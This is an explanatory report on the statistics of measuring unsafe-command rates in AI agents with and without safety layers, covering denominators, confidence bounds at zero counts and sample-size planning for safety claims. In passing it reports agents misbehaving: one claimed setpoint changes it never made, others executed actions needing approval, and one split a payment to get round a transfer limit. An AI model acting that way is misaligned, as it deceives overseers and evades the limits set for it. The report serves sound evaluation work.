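# How many decisions are needed to compare unsafe-command rates between AI safety configurations

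## Governance configurations, decisions and unsafe commands

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running shell commands, sending payments or changing a machine's settings. Some of its commands would do damage, so developers add safety layers, which are components outside the model that check, block, rewrite or escalate commands before they take effect. Developers then report how often unsafe commands still get through, and often claim that the agent is safer with the layer than without it. These claims are about proportions, and when unsafe commands are rare, a test has to be large to estimate their proportion with useful precision. The size needed depends first on what the tester counts.

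A configuration is a complete arrangement of model, instructions, tools and safety layers, tested as a unit. In writing about agents, "governance" mostly refers to the parts of the configuration that limit what the agent may do.

### One agent, four configurations

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language models change settings on a real air-handling plant, which dries the air for a test chamber. In one task, the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber into a target band by changing a setpoint, the value that the plant's controller is set to maintain. Every command went through the same safety layer, which checked whether the run allowed changes to that setpoint, whether the value was within the permitted range, and whether a person had recently written a value to the plant. It also checked the command against limits on the size of each change, the change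 per hour, the total change and the waiting time between changes. If the command passed every check, the layer wrote the value, read it back and recorded the command. Over 14 runs, the layer received 61 commands and refused 25.

The same agent could run in at least four configurations. In one, there is no governance layer, and the agent's commands go straight to the controller. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) report in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* that when they removed the layer from an agent for a power-grid control room, the same model executed every action that should have waited for approval.

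With instructions only, the prompt specifies which setpoint the agent may change and by how much, but nothing checks whether the agent complies. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that a prompt makes a bad sequence of actions less likely but cannot stop one. In the negotiation tasks of *Organizational Control Layer* (2026), policy reminders in the prompt did not prevent unsafe execution.

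Joo and Kim used a blocking gate. A gate with human approval holds the command and asks a person, so its safety depends on how carefully that person reads. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of the company's coding agent in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. The testers caught 143 of these commands. Anthropic's automated classifier, a second model that reviews commands, blocked 937 of the same 1,053. Anthropic was studying its own product, but even after a generous correction for that, human approval would fall well short of a perfect filter.

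A developer can attribute a difference between configurations to the layer only if everything else stays the same. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, makes such a comparison. A language model proposes new targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. In the gated configuration, a program copies the state of the simulated plant, runs the copy 30 minutes forward under the proposal and tests the result against nine constraints. If the proposal fails, the program substitutes the last target that passed. The ungated configuration has the same model, scenarios, random seeds and underlying controller, so a difference between the two comes from the gate. If Rosenthal had also rewritten the prompt for one configuration, nobody could separate the prompt's effect from the gate's.

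### What the rate counts

A decision is one occasion on which the agent could issue a command, whether or not it issues one. The unsafe-command rate is then

unsafe-command rate = executed unsafe commands ÷ decisions.

An unsafe command is proposed when the model issues it, whether or not anything stops it, and executed when it takes effect. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) makes the same distinction between a "violation attempt" and a "realized violation". The miss rate is the share of proposed unsafe commands that the layer lets through.

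Each of these words can be defined in more than one way. "Decision" should include the occasions when the agent issues no command. The program that ran Joo and Kim's plant tests asked the agent every ten minutes to continue, and in one run the agent issued no command for over three hours. Those occasions belong in the denominator, so the 61 commands are not the number of decisions. In the same run, the agent reported five setpoint changes that it had not made, so a tester should count executed commands from the controller's log rather than the agent's account.

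A person, program or model has to label each command as safe or unsafe, and the text of the command may not be enough to decide. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a build command that deletes only regenerable files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because each project's build file defines what "clean" does. A refused command is also not necessarily unsafe. Of the 25 commands that Joo and Kim's layer refused, 15 named a setpoint that the run did not allow. Joo and Kim had deliberately not told the agent which setpoint was allowed, so it was discovering the limit through refusals. In a larger series of Rosenthal's simulations, 534 of the gate's 590 interventions occurred where the operating target was itself at a safety limit. Counting every blocked command as unsafe would make the ungoverned agent look less safe than it is and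 overstate the gate's benefit.

The choice of numerator can change an unsafe-command rate several times over. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked simulated household robots with harmful instructions. With one guardrail, the harmful instruction passed without any intervention in about 82% of unsafe episodes, but the harm occurred in only about 24% of the same episodes. The figures differ because a robot that receives a harmful instruction often fails to carry it out.

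The choice of denominator matters even more. Suppose a log holds 1,000 decisions in 50 episodes, where an episode is one task from start to finish. Forty of the decisions are responses to hazardous requests, and all unsafe commands come from those 40. The agent proposes 20 unsafe commands, at most one per decision, spread over 12 episodes. The layer stops 16 of them, and the other 4 take effect in 3 different episodes.

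| Denominator | Proposed unsafe commands | Executed unsafe commands |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 decisions | 2% | 0.4% |
| The 40 hazardous requests | 50% | 10% |
| The 50 episodes (share with at least one) | 24% | 6% |

The miss rate in this invented log is 4 out of 20, or 20%. One log has given seven percentages, from 0.4% to 50%, and a careless reader could take any of them for "the" rate. They fit together as a product:

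unsafe-command rate = share of decisions that are hazardous × share of those with an unsafe proposal × miss rate

Here the unsafe-command rate is 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.004. The first factor depends on the test set or the workplace, the second on the model and its instructions, and only the third on the layer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions. Calculating an unsafe-command rate from that figure also requires knowing how often dangerous actions are proposed. If one decision in a thousand brings a dangerous proposal, a 17% miss rate leaves 0.017% of decisions unsafe, and if one in ten does, it leaves 1.7%.

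Published figures show how much the first two factors can vary. Without any approval system, the coding agent that Wu and colleagues tested did harm in 19.7% of tasks in one test set and 71.6% in another, where they had hidden the harmful behaviour inside the tools the agent was asked to run. These rates are per task, and a task can take up to 60 steps. Counting whole episodes also hides repeated violations. *Organizational Control Layer* reports an unsafe rate of 88% (44 of 50 episodes) for the unprotected agent, but those episodes contained 205 executed violations.

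A layer can change the denominator of its own unsafe-command rate. When Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and tries something else, so an agent with the classifier may make more decisions per task than one without it. Some of the extra decisions are near-copies of the blocked one. For example, 11 of the 15 forbidden setpoints in Joo and Kim's runs were identical. A tester can guard against this by choosing the unit of counting before the test and reporting the raw counts, including the number of tasks.

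### Attempts and effects in the tool-affordance study

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) examines the gap between proposing an action and executing it. "Tool affordance" means that the model has tools it can act with. The experiment used a simulated bank ledger with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger payments to get round the limit. Each prompt ran in three conditions: without tools, where the model could only answer in words; in a "Hard World", which blocked prohibited transfers; and in a "Soft World", which recorded them but let them complete. Two models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, received plain requests and requests with one of four "stressors", such as a claim of authority or an emergency. Each model received 50 prompts of each kind in each condition, for a total of 1,500 runs.

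Under the complexity stressor, which required some arithmetic before the transfer, Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82% of cases, and 41% took effect. Without tools, the same model never gave advice that broke the rules. This supports Yu and colleagues' general warning that testing a model's text output is a poor substitute for testing its actions.

The step from 82% to 41% is harder to interpret because the 82% comes from runs in the Hard World and the 41% from separate runs in the Soft World, which by design suppresses nothing. Yu and colleagues take the step as a sign that enforcement suppressed about half of the unsafe attempts, but dividing 41 by 82 does not give a miss rate, which needs proposals and executions from the same runs.

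The halving may result from pooling runs from the two worlds. The paper states 50 runs per stressor and condition but gives 100 for this comparison. If 41 of 50 Hard World runs contained an attempted violation and 41 of 50 Soft World runs contained a completed one, pooling them gives 82 violations in 100 runs, 41 of which took effect. This is an inference from the totals; the paper does not report it. Other rates in the same results, such as 85% and 63%, cannot come from 50 runs either, which is consistent with pooling. If the inference is right, the model misbehaved equally often in both worlds, and the rate halved only because the completed violations were divided by 100 runs instead of 50.

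One of the paper's examples also shows that the unit being counted can be ambiguous. When asked to move $2,000, the model in the Soft World made two transfers of $1,000. Each transfer was within the limit, but together they broke the rule. A tester has to decide beforehand whether to count this as one unsafe command or two.

### The binomial model and the terms that go with it

Once the unit is fixed, the usual model for the count is the binomial. It assumes *n* independent decisions, each unsafe with the same probability *p*. The chance of exactly *k* unsafe commands is then

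C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* decisions go wrong. The average count is *n* × *p*.

Decisions from one episode tend to go wrong together, so they are not independent. The value of *p* also varies with the situation. Rosenthal's gate blocked 0, 23 and 25 of 120 proposals at three different operating points of the same column. This variation is a milder problem than dependence, because the model still holds if the tester draws decisions at random from a fixed mix of situations. In that case, *p* is the average over the mix, and the result applies only to that mix.

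This report uses the following example throughout. A developer runs an agent for 300 decisions without a safety layer and records 3 executed unsafe commands, then runs it for another 300 decisions with the layer and records 0. Each set of 300 decisions is an arm of the comparison. The observed unsafe-command rates are 1% without the layer and 0% with it.

The observed rate is an estimate of *p* and can differ from it by chance. If the true rate without the layer is exactly 1%, repeating the 300 decisions with the same agent would give exactly 3 unsafe commands only about 23% of the time. The count would be 0 or 1 in about one repetition in five, and 5 or more in nearly as many.

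A confidence interval is the range of true rates *p* compatible with the observed count. For 3 in 300, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The 95% is the method's confidence level, which means that if testers used the method repeatedly, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. It does not mean that *p* has a 95% chance of lying in this particular interval.

The lower end of the interval is seldom of interest for safety. The upper bound is the highest rate still compatible with the data. Upper bounds here are one-sided at 95% unless stated otherwise, so the whole 5% allowance for error goes to the risk of setting the bound too low. For 3 in 300, the upper bound is about 2.6%, more than twice the observed rate of 1%.

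A significance test compares two arms by calculating the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as the one observed, assuming the layer changed nothing and both arms share one rate. If that probability is below a threshold, usually 5% by convention, people call the difference significant. A difference that is not significant may still be real, because the test may have been too small to detect it.

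A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Planners usually aim for 80%, which means the test would miss a real difference of that size one time in five. They have to set the power before the test, when they choose *n*, and it always refers to a particular difference. A test with ample power to detect a fall from 20% to 2% may have almost none to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

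### Two claims from one result

A reader who sees 3 unsafe commands without the layer and 0 with it might conclude that the unsafe-command rate with the layer is very low, or that the layer made the system safer. These claims need different evidence. The first depends only on the arm with the layer, and specifically on the upper bound for its rate given 0 unsafe commands in 300 decisions. The second is about the difference between the arms, so it requires data from both arms under the same conditions and a split that chance would rarely produce.

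Whether a configuration has a low rate of harm is a separate question from whether it lowers that rate. The approval system that Wu and colleagues built cut harmful outcomes from 71.6% to 7.8% of 102 dangerous tasks, which still left harm in 8 of them. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models running behind a classifier. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% with no permission checks at all, so the classifier could have lowered the rate only slightly.

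## What a count of zero unsafe commands shows

In the running example, the agent with the safety layer executed 0 unsafe commands in 300 decisions, but its true rate may still be above zero. An agent that executes an unsafe command in one decision out of ten would almost never complete 300 decisions without one, whereas an agent that does so once in a thousand decisions usually would. A count of zero therefore rules out only high rates, and the upper bound is the highest rate that remains plausible.

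### The rule of three

Under the binomial model, the chance that all *n* decisions are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 decisions, this gives:

| True unsafe-command rate | Chance of recording 0 in 300 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With *n* = 300, the bound is 0.99%. At any higher rate, fewer than one test in 20 would have recorded no unsafe commands.

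Taking logarithms of the first line gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so *p* is about 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. The shortcut is always slightly higher than the exact bound. For 20 observations it gives 15% instead of 14%, and for 300, 1.00% instead of 0.99%.

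The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. The numerator is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, so 0 of 300 gives a bound of about 0.8% at 90% confidence and 1.5% at 99%.

Another common figure for 0 of 300 is 3.7/n, or about 1.2%, which is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. A two-sided interval splits the 5% allowance for error equally between setting the lower end too high and setting the upper end too low. The upper end therefore solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, and −ln 0.025 is 3.69. When the count is zero, the lower end is 0 and cannot be too high, but the method fixes the split before anyone sees the data. The upper end is thus a one-sided 97.5% bound. Eypasch and colleagues call 3/n the upper limit of "the 95% confidence interval", which can be confused with the two-sided limit, so a tester should state whether a bound is one-sided or two-sided.

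### Why the textbook interval has no width at zero

Most introductory courses teach a different interval, based on the normal distribution:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ n)

When the observed rate is 0, the term under the square root is 0, so the interval is 0% ± 0%. The formula estimates uncertainty from variation in the data, and 300 identical results have no variation. The bootstrap fails for the same reason. It draws repeated samples from the observed results, and every sample from 300 safe decisions contains only safe decisions.

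The formula also works poorly for small counts above zero. For the 3 unsafe commands in 300 decisions without the layer, it gives an interval from −0.1% to 2.1%. A negative rate is impossible, and the upper end is well below the 2.9% that the exact two-sided method gives.

Collecting more data fixes the formula's problem more slowly than one might expect. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the formula's coverage, the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate. With a true rate of 0.5%, the coverage of the nominal 95% interval rises to 94.5% at 591 observations, then drops to 79.2% at 592. This happens because the upper end of the interval for a count of one is about 2.96/n, where n is the number of observations. At 592 observations, it falls just below 0.5%, so the interval excludes the true rate when a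 test has one event, as it already did when a test had none. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 observations, then falls to 85.2% at 954.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, examined the problem for tests of language models. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and, for each accuracy, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated the procedure with five random seeds. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals from the textbook formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also fell short, while the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval, both described below, came close to their nominal level. In real results from a tool-use test with 20 questions, some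 of the textbook intervals had zero width and others extended past 0% or 100%.

The 92.5% figure understates the problem for unsafe commands. Bowyer and colleagues made every accuracy between 0 and 1 equally likely, so few of their simulated tests involved rare events. If the true rate is 0.5% and each test has 100 decisions, 61% of tests will have a count of zero. The textbook interval for those tests is 0% ± 0%, which excludes the true rate, so the interval contains the true rate in only about 39% of all tests.

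A tester whose software returns a zero-width confidence interval may leave it out. Jovanovic and Zalenski (1997), in *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, observed that clinical studies without adverse events commonly reported no interval. Readers then get no statement of uncertainty where they most need one.

### Four methods that work at zero

The Clopper-Pearson method extends the derivation of the rule of three to any count. Its one-sided 95% upper bound is the highest rate that would still produce a count as low as the observed one at least 5% of the time. For a count of zero in n decisions, this bound is exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

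The Wilson method keeps the normal approximation but calculates the uncertainty from each candidate rate *p* instead of from the observed rate. With an observed rate of zero, it keeps every *p* that satisfies

p ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *z* is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. Squaring and rearranging gives an upper end of z²/(n + z²), which is about 1.3% for 0 of 300.

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the test. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a posterior, which is used to find the rate that has 95% of the probability below it. Beta distributions, written Beta(a, b), are convenient priors for proportions. A Beta(a, b) prior has the same weight as having already seen *a* unsafe commands in *a* + *b* decisions. After *k* unsafe commands in *n* further decisions, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n −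 k). The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts extra weight near both ends.

For 0 of 300, the methods give:

| Method | One-sided 95% bound | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval | Chance of 0 in 300 if the true rate equals the one-sided bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.99% | 1.22% | 5% |
| Wilson | 0.89% | 1.26% | 7% |
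| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.99% | 1.22% | 5% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.64% | 0.83% | 15% |

The last column shows the risk of using a smaller upper bound. If the true rate were just above the Jeffreys bound of 0.64%, about 15% of tests would record no unsafe commands, and the bound would be too low in all of them. Brown and colleagues generally favor the Jeffreys interval, but they judged its upper limit too small when the count is zero and replaced it with the Clopper-Pearson limit.

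Brown and colleagues and Bowyer and colleagues both advise against Clopper-Pearson for ordinary use because its intervals are wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists that coverage never fall below the stated level. A safety claim is a good reason to insist, since understating the rate of harm is the error that matters most. The objection also doesn't apply to the one-sided upper bound for a count of zero, because no method that guarantees 95% coverage can give a bound below 0.99% for 0 of 300. If a method gave 0.8%, for example, a true rate of 0.9% would produce a count of zero in more than 5% of tests, and the bound would be too low in all of them.

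The Bayesian interval did well in the simulations, but the setup favoured it, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. When they tried other distributions, Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the textbook formula. For a zero count, this advantage hardly matters if the prior is uniform, because the Bayesian and Clopper-Pearson bounds agree to two decimal places.

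### One, two or three unsafe commands

The same reasoning gives a bound for small counts above zero. The bound is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, has a 5% chance. For a count of one, the equation is

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

where the two terms are the chances of zero and of exactly one unsafe command. For large *n*, the solution is about 4.7/n. Each further event adds a term to the equation and raises the numerator by roughly 1.5.

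| Unsafe commands | Approximate one-sided bound | Bound for 300 decisions | Observed rate in 300 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6% | 0.33% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1% | 0.67% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 2.6% | 1% |

Finding one unsafe command in 300 decisions, rather than none, raises the upper bound on the rate by more than half. This gives testers a strong incentive to dismiss a single unsafe command as a fluke or a fault in the test, so it is best to set the exclusion rules before testing.

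When the total is low, testers may also be tempted to make separate claims about particular kinds of harm. Suppose a log distinguishes ten kinds of unsafe command, and the agent deleted files it should have kept but never leaked a password or made a forbidden payment. If testers apply 3/n to each kind with a zero count, each bound has a 5% risk of error, so the risk that at least one is wrong can be much higher. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) starts from a simple correction. With *M* possible kinds and an allowed error of α, the bound that holds for all the unseen kinds at once is ln(M/α)/n. For ten kinds and 300 decisions, this is about 1.8% instead of 1.0%. *M* has to include the kinds that did occur, because choosing the unseen ones after looking at the data creates the extra risk. The paper then derives tighter bounds that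 use the counts of the kinds that did occur.

This correction is unnecessary for the arm with the layer, which recorded no unsafe commands of any kind. The 1.0% bound therefore applies to its total rate, and the rate of any single kind cannot exceed the total.

### Whether to report a bound or an estimate

Statisticians agree on the arithmetic of the rule of three but not on what a tester should do with the result. Hanley and Lippman-Hand wanted doctors to report the upper bound, and Eypasch and colleagues showed why. They collected published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gall bladder, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. Eypasch and colleagues concluded that it was premature, or even irresponsible, to call such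 an operation "the method of choice" on the basis of a single study.

In the running example, this advice gives a bound of 1.0% with the layer. The bound depends only on the count and the size of the test, so an outsider can check it without trusting the developer's judgement. But it is easy to misread. If the developer had run only 100 decisions with the layer, the bound would have been 3%, higher than the 2.6% bound without the layer, even though the layer itself would be no worse. Eypasch and colleagues make the same point about small surgical series, where the high bound reflects a shortage of data rather than a higher risk.

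Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object to using such a bound as an estimate. Their example is Smith's newborn daughter, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme. The programme had tested about 13,000 babies before her without a false positive. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000, so the chance that she had it depended heavily on the test's false-positive rate. If that rate is taken to be zero, as observed, she certainly had the disorder. With the rule-of-three bound of 3 in 13,000, the chance is only about 2%. With an intermediate rate of 1 in 13,000, it is 4.9%, as Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) calculated in *The First Positive*. Using the upper bound is incautious here because it makes the disease look less likely.

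Suppose an agent issues no unsafe commands in 300 decisions without a safety layer, and the developer uses the 1% upper bound as a "conservative" baseline. With the layer, the agent issues none in 3,000 decisions, which gives an upper bound of 0.1%. Dividing one bound by the other suggests a tenfold improvement, although the agent issued no unsafe commands in either arm and the layer may have had no effect.

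Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the whole posterior and basing the prior on real information. They reject noninformative priors because these give different results when the count is zero and put half their probability on rates above 50%, which hardly anyone believes of a serious side effect. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-rays caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent caused them in 0.15% of patients. They chose a prior for the new agent with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the rate was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the posterior mean was 0.022%, and the 95% upper bound was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

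This example also shows that an informative prior can contain strong assumptions that nobody notices. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, 167 patients would still show no reactions about 78% of the time, so the data hardly distinguish the two agents. Yet the estimated risk fell to a seventh of its starting value. The beta distribution that fits the two stated judgements, Beta(0.042, 27.96), puts about two-thirds of its weight on rates below one in a million, which a doctor could find absurd even after accepting both judgements.

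The running example has the same problem. Because the rate without the layer was about 1%, a developer might choose a prior with that mean for the arm with the layer. Beta(1, 99), which has the weight of 100 earlier decisions, gives a bound of 0.75% after 0 unsafe commands in 300 decisions. Beta(0.1, 9.9) has the same mean and the weight of only 10 decisions, yet it gives a bound of 0.19%, again because it concentrates its weight close to zero. A developer who wants a low figure could pick the second prior and describe it as the weaker assumption.

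Bowyer and colleagues prefer uniform priors because reliable prior information is usually missing and a particular choice is hard to justify. Their position is more persuasive for a published safety claim, since readers may not share the developer's prior and the developer has an interest in the outcome. An informative prior is more useful inside an organisation that has relevant earlier tests and must make a decision, provided the organisation also checks the result under other priors.

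In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose comparing options by a single number, which is 2/(5n) when the count is zero and the observed rate otherwise. The formula 2/(5n) approximates an estimate that Quigley and Revie had derived by minimising the largest expected error. In their example, a hospital had 2 complications in 500 insertions of feeding tubes, a rate of 0.4%, and then none in 125 after it introduced a new X-ray check. The rule of three gives a bound of 2.4% for the later period, which is too high to support a claim of improvement. Their formula gives 0.32%, from which they infer that the check reduced the risk.

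That inference goes beyond the data. If the check had left the rate at 0.4%, the hospital would still have had about a 61% chance of recording no complications in 125 insertions. In the running example, the formula gives 0.13% with the layer against 1% without it, an apparent reduction of seven-eighths. But it would have given a rate below 1% after only 41 safe decisions, because 2/(5 × 41) is about 0.98%. An agent with an unchanged rate of 1% would complete 41 decisions without an unsafe command about two times in three, so a layer that does nothing would usually appear to lower the rate.

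Quigley and colleagues also rightly object to combining upper bounds. Suppose an agent proposes 20 unsafe commands in 1,000 decisions and the layer stops all of them. The upper bounds are 2.9% for the rate of unsafe proposals and 14% for the miss rate. Their product is 0.40%, whereas the direct bound for 0 executed unsafe commands in 1,000 decisions is 0.30%. Each bound already includes an allowance for bad luck, so multiplying them counts that allowance twice. Their other complaint, that the rule of three has no simple equivalent for non-zero counts, matters less now that any statistics package can calculate the bounds.

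Forecasting incidents still requires an estimate of the rate, and with 0 unsafe commands in 300 decisions, the choice of estimate is largely a convention. The formula of Quigley and colleagues gives 0.13%, the mean under the Jeffreys prior is 0.17%, and the mean under the uniform prior is 0.33%. Over 10,000 decisions, that is about 13, 17 and 33 unsafe commands, compared with about 100 at the upper bound. The data give no reason to prefer any of the three estimates, so a forecast should give a range and state the assumptions behind it, whereas a safety claim should lead with the upper bound.

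### How to word a zero result

A full statement gives the count, the number of decisions, the kind of bound and the conditions of the test:

> "The agent executed no unsafe commands in 300 decisions on this task set. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its unsafe-command rate is 1.0%, assuming independent decisions."

In a table, "0/300 (95% upper bound 1.0%, one-sided)" is enough to report zero unsafe commands in 300 decisions. The two-sided equivalent is "0/300 (95% interval 0–1.2%, Clopper-Pearson)". A Bayesian statement must include the prior: "Given a uniform prior, there is a 95% probability that the unsafe-command rate is below 1.0%."

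That last claim is too strong without a prior, because the 95% then describes the method rather than this particular rate. "The unsafe-command rate is below 1%" is even stronger, because it omits the confidence level. "An unsafe-command rate of 0%" is accurate only as a description of the sample, and unless the sample size is given, readers can't tell whether the test had 30 decisions or 30,000.

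Zero unsafe commands in 300 decisions supports a true rate of "fewer than 1 in 100" at 95% confidence. It does not support "fewer than 1 in 300" at that level. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 300, a test of 300 decisions would still record no unsafe commands about 37% of the time.

To support the claim that the layer blocked every unsafe command, we need its miss rate, which is the share of proposed unsafe commands that it fails to stop. The denominator is therefore the number of unsafe commands the agent proposed, not all 300 decisions. If the agent proposed only 3 and the layer stopped them all, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 63%. The claim that the layer cut unsafe commands from 1% to 0% also requires evidence that the layer caused the difference between the arms. With 300 decisions in each arm, that difference is only 3 commands. Even if the layer had no effect, all 3 would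 fall in the arm without it about one time in eight by chance.

Other wordings overstate the risk. "Up to 1% of the agent's decisions are unsafe" presents the upper bound as a finding, but the test found no unsafe decisions. An accurate wording is "The test could not rule out a rate of 0.9%."

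## How many decisions it takes to show that a rate is low

A tester who knows in advance which bound to claim can work backwards to the size of the test. Suppose the claim is that the unsafe-command rate is below a limit p₀. Rearranging the zero-count formula gives the number of decisions needed, all without an unsafe command:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p₀)

For a limit of 1%, this gives 299 decisions, so the 300 clean decisions in the running example are just enough. By the rule of three, n is about 3/p₀, so a limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many decisions.

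Under this plan, the tester cannot claim that the rate is below the limit if even one unsafe command occurs. The tester can instead plan a longer test that allows one, two or three unsafe commands. The required n is then the smallest number of decisions at which a configuration whose true rate equals the limit has at most a 5% chance of producing no more than the allowed number.

| Limit on the rate | None allowed | One allowed | Two allowed | Three allowed |
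|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 | 77,535 |

At 99% confidence, the figures for a clean test rise to 459, 4,603 and 46,050.

The tester has to decide before the test how many unsafe commands to allow. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, and the tester plans a test of 2,995 decisions that allows no unsafe commands, but records one. The tester then extends the test to 4,742 decisions, because a test of that size allows one. A configuration whose true rate is 0.1% now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

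### The risk of failing a good configuration

These sample sizes control only the risk of passing a bad configuration. The risk of failing a good one can be much larger. With 2,995 decisions and no unsafe commands allowed, a configuration with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, passes only about 22% of the time. Even at 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, it passes only about 74% of the time. Longer tests that allow a few unsafe commands are kinder to good configurations:

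| True rate | 2,995 decisions, none allowed | 4,742, one allowed | 6,294, two allowed | 7,752, three allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the limit) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 31% | 39% | 46% |
| 0.02% | 55% | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| 0.01% | 74% | 92% | 97% | 99% |

To have an 80% chance of passing a test that allows no unsafe commands, a configuration must have a true unsafe-command rate of about one-thirteenth of the limit. A developer who picks this test because it is the shortest may well see a configuration fail even though its true rate is below the limit.

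It is better to choose n and the allowed number together, which requires two rates: the limit, and the rate the developer realistically expects. The developer starts with no unsafe commands allowed, finds n from the limit and calculates the chance of passing at the expected rate. If that chance is too low, the developer allows one more unsafe command and repeats the calculation. For a limit of 0.1% and at least an 80% chance of passing, the smallest plans are:

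| Expected true rate | Decisions | Unsafe commands allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 2,995 | 0 | 86% |
| 0.01% | 4,742 | 1 | 92% |
| 0.02% | 6,294 | 2 | 87% |
| 0.05% | about 19,400 | 12 | 82% |

The last plan needs so many decisions because the test has to distinguish a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1%, and the counts these rates produce overlap heavily unless both are well above zero. Engineers call this a compliance test plan. The international standard *Reliability testing* (IEC, 2019) covers such plans for success ratios.

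GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, apply the same logic to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, whose workings the buyer cannot see. They count an episode as a failure if the controller exceeds its safety budget or doesn't complete its task, and they accept a controller only if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%. One controller failed in 4.51% of 10,000 simulated episodes, but they rejected it because its upper bound, adjusted for testing 15 conditions, was 5.05%. Its true failure rate may well be below 5%, but it was too close to that limit for 10,000 episodes to show it.

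### Choosing the limit

The limit should depend on how often the agent will act and how much harm an unsafe command does. At 10,000 decisions a day, a limit of 1% still allows 100 unsafe commands a day.

| Limit on the rate | Unsafe commands permitted at 10,000 decisions a day | Clean decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 a day | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10 a day | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1 a day | 29,956 |
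| 0.000027% | 1 a year | about 10.9 million |

To show that a configuration will average less than one unsafe command over some period, the tester needs about three times as many decisions as the agent will make in that period, all without an unsafe command. This follows from the rule of three. For a year of use, the tester needs about three years' worth of such decisions.

Severity changes the limit just as much. Suppose a company accepts an average loss of $1,000 a day from this agent. If an unsafe command costs $10 to fix, the company can tolerate a rate of 1%. At $1,000 per command, the tolerable rate is 0.01%. At $100,000, it is one in a million, which takes about 3 million decisions without an unsafe command to show. A single limit for all unsafe commands therefore makes little sense when some overwrite a file that has a backup and others delete a production database. If a single loss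 could ruin the company, the limit should be lower than this calculation gives, because the calculation considers only the average loss.

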